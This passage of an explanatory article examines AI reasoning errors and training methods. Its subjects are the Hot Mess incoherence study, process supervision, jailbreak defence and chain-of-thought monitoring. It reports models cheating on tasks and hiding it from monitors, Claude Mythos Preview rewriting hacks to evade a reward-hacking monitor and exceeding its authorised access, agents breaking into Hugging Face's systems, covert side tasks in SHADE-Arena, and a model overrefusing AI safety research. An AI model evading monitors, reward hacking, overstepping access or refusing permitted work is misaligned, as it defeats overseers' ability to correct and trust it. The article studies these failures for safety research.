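The first two assistants have the same average error, but the first never reports the rack, while the second reports it half the time. Averaging ten estimates would eliminate the second assistant's error but leave the first's unchanged.

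A repeated mistake doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. An assistant might answer 8 every time because its goal is to avoid reports, or because it misreads the same table on every run.

### The "Hot Mess" study

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's Fellows programme, used this split to investigate whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. It measures "incoherence" as variance's share of total error, shown in the last column of the table.

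The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automated tests, and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being disconnected. The models usually answered each question at least 30 times.

On multiple-choice questions, a model gave a probability for each option, and the main measure used the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* in place of squared distances:

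error = *D*(right answer, average prediction) + average of *D*(average prediction, one run's prediction)

The average prediction comes from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on half its runs and 0.1 on the other half. Its error is 1.20, made up of 0.69 from bias and 0.51 from variance, so its incoherence is 42%. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its incoherence is 70%. The measure therefore depends on how confident the model is as well as how often it changes its answer. Two other versions of the formula gave similar results.

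Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Difficulty could explain this, since hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found substantially more incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. In the software tasks, incoherence also rose with the number of actions.

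The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their consistency stayed about the same or fell slightly. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

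Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is much harder with an agent's actions, because an agent can't send a customer ten messages and then average them.

Hägele and colleagues' blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They see their results as some evidence that future failures may look more like such industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They are still concerned about bad goals that developers train for by mistake.

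### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if nearly all of its error were variance, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that a deceptive model could behave well while researchers were measuring it.

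Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the effect of model size is complex, while the effect of task length is "extremely robust", and argued that a powerful model with low bias would be safer than one with high bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. The reply counts deception as bias, since a deceptive model consistently produces an outcome people don't want. This answers the objection about definitions but not the one about measurement, because a deceptive model that behaves well in every test adds nothing to the measured bias.

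The finding about length may have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the scatter would come from the questions. The correlation would still hold, but it wouldn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent.

Some of the variation may not be error. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a coherent model can vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. Its test uses questions that are high-stakes or have clearly desirable answers, and a judge sorts each model's repeated answers into incompatible positions. Frontier models scored well, while models fine-tuned on narrow data often contradicted themselves. Ambiguity could explain some of the variation on questions about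 being disconnected, but it is a weaker explanation for science questions with one correct answer.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose the assistant says that a rack has a 20% chance of being overloaded, and that an accident has a probability of 0.55 if it is and 0.05 if it isn't. The overall probability must then be

0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15

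An assistant that says 0.08 when asked directly is contradicting itself. Among seven frontier models, the two most coherent by this test reasoned the least. When different wordings led the same model to reason for longer, its coherence didn't reliably rise or fall. This test measures a different kind of coherence from consistency across runs, so these findings don't refute the Hot Mess result. But they count against a general rule that long reasoning makes models incoherent.

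Bias can also matter more than variance. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), models judged how particular groups of people see things, and bias accounted for most of the differences in error between them. Post-training cut variance about tenfold, while bias generally rose. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that repeated runs often give the same wrong answer, especially in reasoning models. However, it measured this only on questions that most runs got wrong, which selects for shared mistakes.

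Even real variance can have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes agents that lose track of something they read earlier, agents that never look for a hazard they could have found, and agents that see the hazard but give it the wrong weight. It proposes testing for the first type by repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides. It reports no data, but Anthropic did something close to this test when it gave Mythos 5 scope reminders, which worked best when they were the last thing the model had read.

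### From reasoning to action in poker

A researcher needs a task in which a program can check each step to find the faulty one. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used Texas Hold'em poker. Before each move, a model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule for deciding, and its decision. Pot odds are the cost of staying in the hand divided by the pot including that payment, so paying 10 to stay in for a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call, which means matching the current bet.

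The models nearly always did what they had decided. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a simple program to infer Haiku's decision from phrases in its free text, the apparent rate was 26%, because the program often recorded an option that Haiku had mentioned but rejected.

The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Haiku's decisions differed from those of a reference program 38% of the time. Wang sorted the errors that could be classified:

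| Source of the error | Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicted the model's own numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close decision | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise, but then called because of the hand's "marginal strength". The warehouse assistant made a similar mistake. It had the right numbers but argued that an unlikely accident needs no report.

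Of Haiku's 218 contradictions, 99.5% erred toward caution, so they weren't random. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of its decisions, so Haiku was able to follow the rule more often than it did without that instruction.

Haiku endorsed the rule and then ignored it. A good poker player might distrust such a simple rule, especially against several opponents, but a sound reasoner would say so and use a better one. Haiku may have used caution as one of its criteria all along without including it in the rule it wrote down.

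### Acting on a false map

A false belief, such as an inaccurate estimate of the chance of winning, can make a system look as if it has the wrong goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal, one square at a time, with the whole grid in its prompt. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations.

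On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. In these cases, the model seems to have been heading for the goal but using an inaccurate map of the grid. Someone who watched only its moves might conclude that it had another goal, or none.

The percentage is only a rough guide to how many errors false beliefs caused. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the reconstructed maps, so the probe must have made some mistakes. A wrong map can also make a wrong move look right by chance, because on an open grid two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. When the researchers altered the activations at the positions the probe used, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change, so they haven't shown that the model used this map to choose its moves.

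Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some grids that had no door to open. The model collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The behaviour may be only an association that the instructions failed to suppress, though it could easily look like a goal of collecting keys.

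Associations can also build up during a task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on managing a share portfolio with a stated goal, such as cutting emissions, while emails and news pushed them towards a different one. All four models drifted from their goal to some degree. The drift was linked to the models' tendency to continue earlier patterns, which increased as the context became longer.

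### When reasoning weakens safe conduct

Faulty reasoning can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. All four gave harmful responses more often with thinking on. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 7.6% to 23.1%, while accuracy in mathematics rose from 11.7% to 42.9%. The models tended to focus on carrying out the request in detail and overlook the safety problem.

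Only the thinking mode changed in this comparison, so it caused the difference. But it may have done so because of how these models learned to refuse. With thinking off, some of the components that support refusal focused on the empty space where the chain of thought would have been. A model trained to refuse after long reasoning might behave differently.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning quality. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on solutions to school mathematics problems. In one version of the solutions, another model rewrote the reasoning to include shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first answer without re-examining it. The other version had reasoning of similar length without such shortcuts. Harmful responses rose by an average of 14.9 percentage points after training with the shortcuts and 1.8 points after training without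 them. One model accounted for all of the 1.8-point increase, and the average rate in the other seven fell slightly.

Length can't explain this difference. Exposure to mathematics problems can't either, because training on similar text with a copying task left the rate almost unchanged. The rewriting may have altered other features of the text, but the shortcuts are the most likely cause. According to Yan and colleagues, the shortcuts didn't lead to wrong answers or contain anything harmful. A developer who checked only the answers would have kept these examples, and the models would have learned careless reasoning that also affected how they handled dangerous requests.

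*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an "alignment collapse" as reasoning gets longer. In its first experiments, however, "alignment" means accuracy on mathematics and logic problems that contain added distracting text. Embedding competition problems in irrelevant scenarios lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 31.7% to 28.8% without reasoning, and from 49.2% to 32.9% with the longest reasoning. Its accuracy fell more when it reasoned, but it still scored higher on the distracting version than it had without reasoning. GLM4.6, which solved nearly all the logic problems, lost at most 0.3 points.

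Wu and colleagues also found that the models they tested refused more than 99% of plainly harmful requests, with or without reasoning. Reasoning usually made the models less likely to refuse when somebody was deliberately trying to get past their safeguards. The results therefore don't show that long reasoning makes a model unsafe without such attempts.

### Will better models stop making these errors?

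The competence objection is strongest for these errors. An assistant that skips a line in the records or misjudges the position of a wall needs to become more capable, and newer models make fewer such errors. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely contradicted its own poker rule, distracting text hardly affected GLM4.6, and the frontier models in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* seldom took incompatible positions. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to keep agents on course over long tasks.

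But people give better models longer tasks. Suppose a model makes an irreparable mistake on one step in 1,000. It will fail about 10% of 100-step tasks. A better model that makes such a mistake on one step in 5,000, but works on 2,000-step tasks, will fail about 33% of them. Models that notice and repair their own mistakes would fail less often. It is uncertain how much the newest models still scatter on long tasks, because the Hot Mess results come from models more than a year old.

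Some of these errors also don't come from a lack of ability. Haiku followed its rule more often once Wang insisted on it, and Yan's models became less safe after training that never taught them a wrong answer. If the results on group perspectives apply more widely, post-training may also turn scattered errors into consistent ones. The company could catch an assistant that varies between 8 and 22 by running it twice, but that check would miss one that answers 8 every time.

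## Can the reasoning itself be trained?

An assistant that answers 8 every time will keep doing so unless its training penalizes that answer. Training on results penalizes it only when the 8 leads to bad decisions. Process supervision is more direct because it scores the intermediate steps. It would mark down the faulty line in the coffee bean riddle even though the answer was correct.

### The case for supervising steps

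Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision in 2022 on behalf of Ought, which was developing an AI research assistant called Elicit. They proposed breaking long tasks into small parts that each make sense on their own, then training a system on each part with human examples and feedback. To help someone find out whether iron supplements would help them, the system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard the irrelevant or unreliable ones, and summarise the rest. A person could check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements worked.

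This matters most where results are slow or impossible to collect. A developer can't score a thirty-year forecast for decades, but somebody can examine the argument for it today. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected capable systems to game any measure of results, for example by tampering with the sensors that supply it. Developers who don't train on results don't reward this kind of gaming.

They were unsure whether developers would keep to the approach. Developers of a system with separate parts can almost always improve a given measure by adjusting all the parts together, but the parts then stop having clear jobs. Reasoning models are now mostly trained as a whole. A single network writes the entire chain of thought, and much of its training scores only the final answer.

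### How a step-scoring model works

To build a step-scoring reward model, people label the steps of many written solutions as correct or incorrect and train the model to predict the labels. Developers commonly score a new solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. Four steps rated 0.9 each give a score of 0.66, while three rated 0.95 and one rated 0.2 give 0.17, even if the final answer is right. Developers can use the score to choose between solutions or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

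OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compares such a model with one that learned only from final answers. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest. The step-scoring model picked solutions with correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Safer methods can make a system perform worse, which is called an alignment tax. OpenAI described the tax here as negative because process supervision improved performance.

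This comparison tested how well the two models choose among finished solutions. Training a model to raise its step scores is riskier, because it also reinforces whatever the scorer overrates. OpenAI didn't know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics, and later evidence is mixed even for arithmetic. In the small experiment by Palandye and colleagues, rewarding only the steps led to less well-formed reasoning than rewarding only the answers.

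### Scoring reasoning on open questions

A grader can often judge a step in a calculation by itself, but a piece of advice depends on how the whole argument handles a person's aims and constraints. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, therefore score the entire chain of thought against a checklist for each question. GPT-4o writes the checklist by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one and listing the considerations that make the preferred one better. During reinforcement learning, another model rates the chain of thought on each item from 2 to 10, where 6 means adequate. If the average rating is *s*, the raw reward is

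*c* = max((*s* − 6)/4, 0)

Good reasoning tends to come with good answers (the correlation was about 0.5), so adding *c* to the reward would partly pay twice for the same quality. Liu and colleagues subtract the part that the answer's own score, *r*, already predicts:

bonus = max(*c* − *α* × *r*, 0)

Here *α* is a running average of *c*/*r*. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and two answers both score 0.8, so the predicted part is 0.4 for each. One answer's chain of thought has an average rating of 9, so its *c* is 0.75 and it gets a bonus of 0.35. The other's has an average rating of 7, so its *c* is 0.25 and it gets no bonus. Outcome supervision would treat the two answers equally, whereas the bonus favours the one with the better-rated reasoning.

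Liu and colleagues trained five small models with and without this bonus, and GPT-4.1 compared the answers on three sets of questions. The versions with the bonus won more often than they lost, by an average margin of 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The better answers are useful, but they don't establish that the reasoning became sound. The bonus also can't fall below zero, so terrible reasoning lowers a model's reward no more than adequate reasoning does. A warehouse assistant could satisfy an item such as "considers how likely an accident is" by writing 0.08, unless the judge compared that number with the records.

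### Steps that please the grader

A more basic objection from critics of process supervision is that a grader sees only what the model writes, not the many computations the network performs before writing each line. Developers can reward lines that look right to the grader, but they can't be sure that those lines drive the model's decision.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's partial answer was to limit how much computation happens between readable steps. A component that only decides whether a study is relevant has little room for a hidden plan. But current models can solve substantial mathematics problems without writing anything down, so the limit would have to be tight, and a tight limit could also prevent the thinking that makes a model useful.

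Another version of process supervision doesn't require readable reasoning. An agent proposes an action, a reviewer scores the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the developers never adjust the score based on what happens afterwards. This is sometimes called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An assistant trained this way would get no reward for deleting hazard reports to improve next month's safety figures, because those figures don't affect its score.

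An AI system rewarded according to reviewers' judgments of its proposals could still get more reward by making them look better than they are. Training would favour whatever explanations reviewers found convincing, and where reviewers couldn't check a claim, a false one might be rewarded as much as a true one. Checking can also take a lot of effort, because a reviewer judging a step late in a long project may have to reconstruct much of the work that led up to it.

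AI graders can be fooled in the same way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of the system that monitors training for reward hacking. The monitor flagged about 90% of the tested hacks often enough for Anthropic to treat them as severe. One hack it didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it.

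### Reasoning from written rules

If developers have written down how a model should behave, they can train it to reason from that text. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for this purpose in 2024. In the fine-tuning stage, a model receives a request and the relevant rules, then writes a chain of thought that applies the rules, followed by an answer. A judge keeps the examples with good reasoning and answers. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules. In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge that has the rules scores the model's answers without seeing its chain of thought.

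By the formula for the optimum, the fine-tuning stage gives rule-based reasoning a head start, which rewards for answers alone preserve but don't increase.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, use two similar stages to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, but they score the reasoning as well as the response during reinforcement learning. Their model first learns from examples to begin its chain of thought with a paragraph about the safety of the request. One judge then rates the request's complexity and rewards a paragraph that deals only with safety and has a suitable level of detail, checking for excess so that the model can't gain by padding. Another judge gives the response +1 if it refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

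In a model distilled from one of DeepSeek's, this training cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts in the WildJailbreak set from 68.7% to 5.6%. Wei and colleagues explain the need for detail with a simple mathematical model. If a request mixes one harmful idea with *k* harmless ones, the harmful idea makes up 1/(*k* + 1) of it, or a tenth when *k* is 9. In their model, the number of safety judgments needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to *k*.

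For the most complex attacks, 24.8% of a small model's chain of thought concerned safety when the model refused, compared with 6.4% when the attack succeeded. This fits the theory, but the lower share could be a result of the attack succeeding rather than a cause, because a model that has gone along with a request fills its chain of thought with work on the task.

The training reward also has a weakness, because it is the sum of the two judges' scores and neither score depends on whether the safety paragraph supports the response. A model could write a good analysis, refuse without relying on it, and still get the maximum reward.

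*Alignment-Weighted DPO* provides some evidence that a model can reason correctly but answer unsafely, or reason incorrectly but answer safely. The researchers fine-tuned models on reasoned responses to harmful requests and found that about 15% of the remaining failures were of these two kinds. To correct them, they adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. An AI judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately, and training gives more weight to whichever differs more between the two responses. If the better response is 6 points less harmful in its reasoning and 2 points less harmful in its answer, the reasoning gets 6/8 of the weight. But because the judge scores only harmfulness, a harmless argument that doesn't support its conclusion would still score well.

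### Reasons as well as rules

Anthropic uses its constitution to produce examples and rankings for training. The January 2026 version replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations might help when no rule covers a situation, as when OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but broke into Hugging Face's systems.

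Anthropic also judges what goes on inside a model partly by the constitution. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), quotes the company's August 2026 definition of misalignment, which applies to a model's computations as well as its outputs. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution. This is close to reasoning alignment, which also depends on what a person would accept on inspection. But according to thezvi, the definition excludes honest mistakes. An assistant that chose 0.08 to avoid writing a report would probably count as misaligned, while one that misread the records would not.

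There is little direct evidence that explanations generalise better than rules. A good test would train two copies of a model on the same rules, add the reasons for only one of them, and compare the copies in new situations. The closest available comparison comes from *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, which fine-tuned the small model Llama 2 7B on safety examples with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the share of requests that led to harmful responses:

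| Type of harmful request | Ordinary safety examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| In an altered writing style | 31.9% | 11.3% |
| With persuasion techniques | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Encoded or encrypted | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| In various languages | 50.3% | 7.8% |

The model that learned from reasoned examples did better in every category, with almost no difference in general usefulness. However, it also learned to write out its thoughts before answering, and the extra computation may explain part of the improvement. The reasons in the examples were about individual requests, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about a document of general principles.

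Another experiment in the same paper supports the view that ordinary safety training can leave refusals detached from reasoning. The researchers switched off the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that were most useful for judging whether answers to reasoning questions were true. Probes of the model's activations then did little better than chance on those questions but could still distinguish safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly. This difference is partly to be expected, because the researchers picked the heads for their role in the reasoning questions. Telling safe answers from unsafe ones was also much easier to begin with, and the model may have had many ways to do it.

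Training towards a constitution also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended reasons. Anthropic found that a Claude model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance in its safety datasets, which had led the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. A prompt's style is not a reason to refuse it under any of Anthropic's principles.

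### Checking every step of a proof

Formal proof checking is the strictest form of step scoring. In a language such as Lean, each step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by rules built into the checker, so a persuasive style does not affect whether a step passes.

The checker verifies the finished proof, not how the model found it. The model might have guessed the key step or tried a thousand bad ideas first. The theorem is true either way, but a principal who wants to predict an assistant's next decision needs to know what produced the last one.

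Checking also requires an exact statement of what to prove. A checker can confirm that 0.15 × 100 is greater than 10 and that the warehouse company's rule then requires a report, but not that the records support 0.15 or that the loss should count as 100. If somebody writes the rule down incorrectly, the checker may certify a valid proof of the wrong conclusion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua caution that even in mathematics, not every training reward matches the real goal. They also give the example of optimised code that passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an input nobody tested.

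### Better reasoning or better concealment

Most reasoning can only be graded by a fallible grader, and scoring a chain of thought with one can teach a model to hide the faults in its reasoning. The formula for the optimum shows how this might happen. Suppose an agent gets a task that it can't complete honestly. At the start, it gives up on 90% of attempts, cheats and admits it in its chain of thought on 9.9%, and cheats silently on 0.1%. Cheating earns a reward of 1, because the program that checks the result accepts it, while giving up earns 0. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 1 whenever the agent admits to cheating.

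| Drift penalty | Monitor's score used in training? | Gives up | Cheats and admits it | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (*β* = 0.5) | No | 54.9% | 44.6% | 0.5% |
| Stronger (*β* = 0.5) | Yes | 89.4% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| Weaker (*β* = 0.1) | No | 0.04% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Weaker (*β* = 0.1) | Yes | 3.9% | 0.4% | 95.7% |

With the stronger drift penalty, the model stays close to its starting point, and the monitor reduces cheating from 45% of attempts to about 11%. With the weaker penalty, the model still cheats on 96% of attempts, but fewer than one in 200 of its chains of thought contain an admission. A developer who read them might conclude that the monitor had worked.

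In *CoT Monitoring*, too, OpenAI found that heavy optimisation led agents to hide their intent, while lighter use of the monitor produced more capable and better-aligned agents. Because it is hard to tell when agents have started hiding their intent, the researchers suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the benefits of training on the chain of thought so that it remains useful as evidence.

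Anthropic observed a similar difference when it tested the monitor that looks for reward hacking during training. It had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. With one attempt per transcript, the model made some hacks harder to detect, but none fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. Still, the test illustrates how much less effective a monitor can become when a model can repeatedly adjust to its verdicts.

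OpenAI avoids this pressure by not scoring the chain of thought, and argues that training still selects for thoughts that help a model reach a high-scoring answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on checkable results can make reasoning easier to monitor under some conditions. But a thought can be useful without being sound, and training doesn't directly correct faults in reasoning that isn't scored.

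An ordinary drift penalty may also affect the chain of thought. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. The model trained with a drift penalty reasoned unfaithfully when it cheated, while the model trained without one reasoned faithfully. This may be because the penalty covers the chain of thought as well as the actions. If the starting model seldom writes about cheating, a model can keep the penalty low by writing innocent-looking reasoning while its actions change. The stronger penalty in the example above might therefore have a drawback that the table leaves out. However, there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance.

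### Chains of thought exposed by mistake

Developers can put pressure on the reasoning without meaning to. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes consisted of tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

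Exposure doesn't always affect the reward. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score whatever the model wrote in its chain of thought. But in some of the exposed episodes, the chain of thought also reached preference models, a type of reward model. These might well give a lower score to a response that contains a plan to cheat. Developers could measure the effect by altering only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and checking whether the rewards change.

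Anthropic revisited the problem in August and, according to the passages that thezvi quotes, estimated that exposed reasoning occurred in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 1.4% or less for three versions of Opus. The 5.1% and the earlier 8% may not count the same thing, and thezvi describes the newer figures as lower bounds. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

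In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the exposure had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned. One result was worrying. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Another result was more reassuring. Replacing the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance, so the exact wording doesn't seem to have contained useful hidden information.

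By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability in Mythos Preview, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result can't establish the cause, because Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors and might have been better at keeping secrets even without the exposure. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing it with a similar model trained without the error.

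Fixing the reward code may not remove all the pressure on a model's reasoning. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones in the same way. Some much earlier models in that sequence had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model could learn to do the same by imitation, even if its own rewards never depended on its chain of thought.

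### Training with less reason to hide

The danger of concealment depends partly on what else is rewarded. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model exceeding its authorised access, Anthropic added training tasks designed to provoke and penalise this behaviour. The reward covered only whether the model avoided the behaviour, not whether it finished the task, so a covert violation would have no advantage over good conduct. In the cheating example, silent cheating would then earn 0, the same as giving up, and training would leave the ratio between them at 1 to 900.

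Anthropic also keeps its training data separate from its monitoring. When a monitor finds a problem, researchers build a simple test that reproduces it, then develop a remedy using different data. Because they don't train directly against the monitor, it can still provide fairly independent evidence about whether the remedy worked. Some information from the monitor still reaches the training process, since its findings influence which problems the researchers try to fix.

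A developer can also reward a model for revealing more, instead of penalising what it reveals. The additional training stage that Bakker and Anwar tested made chains of thought more informative. Some of Anthropic's new tasks took a related approach. They started from a point where the model had apparently already misbehaved, and trained it to admit this and avoid making things worse.

Even this kind of training can go wrong. A later dataset was meant to teach models to report their own misconduct, but a bug also trained them to imitate it. An early version of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview, at a comparable stage, to continue harmful behaviour that someone had already written into its response. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the model saw the faulty data.
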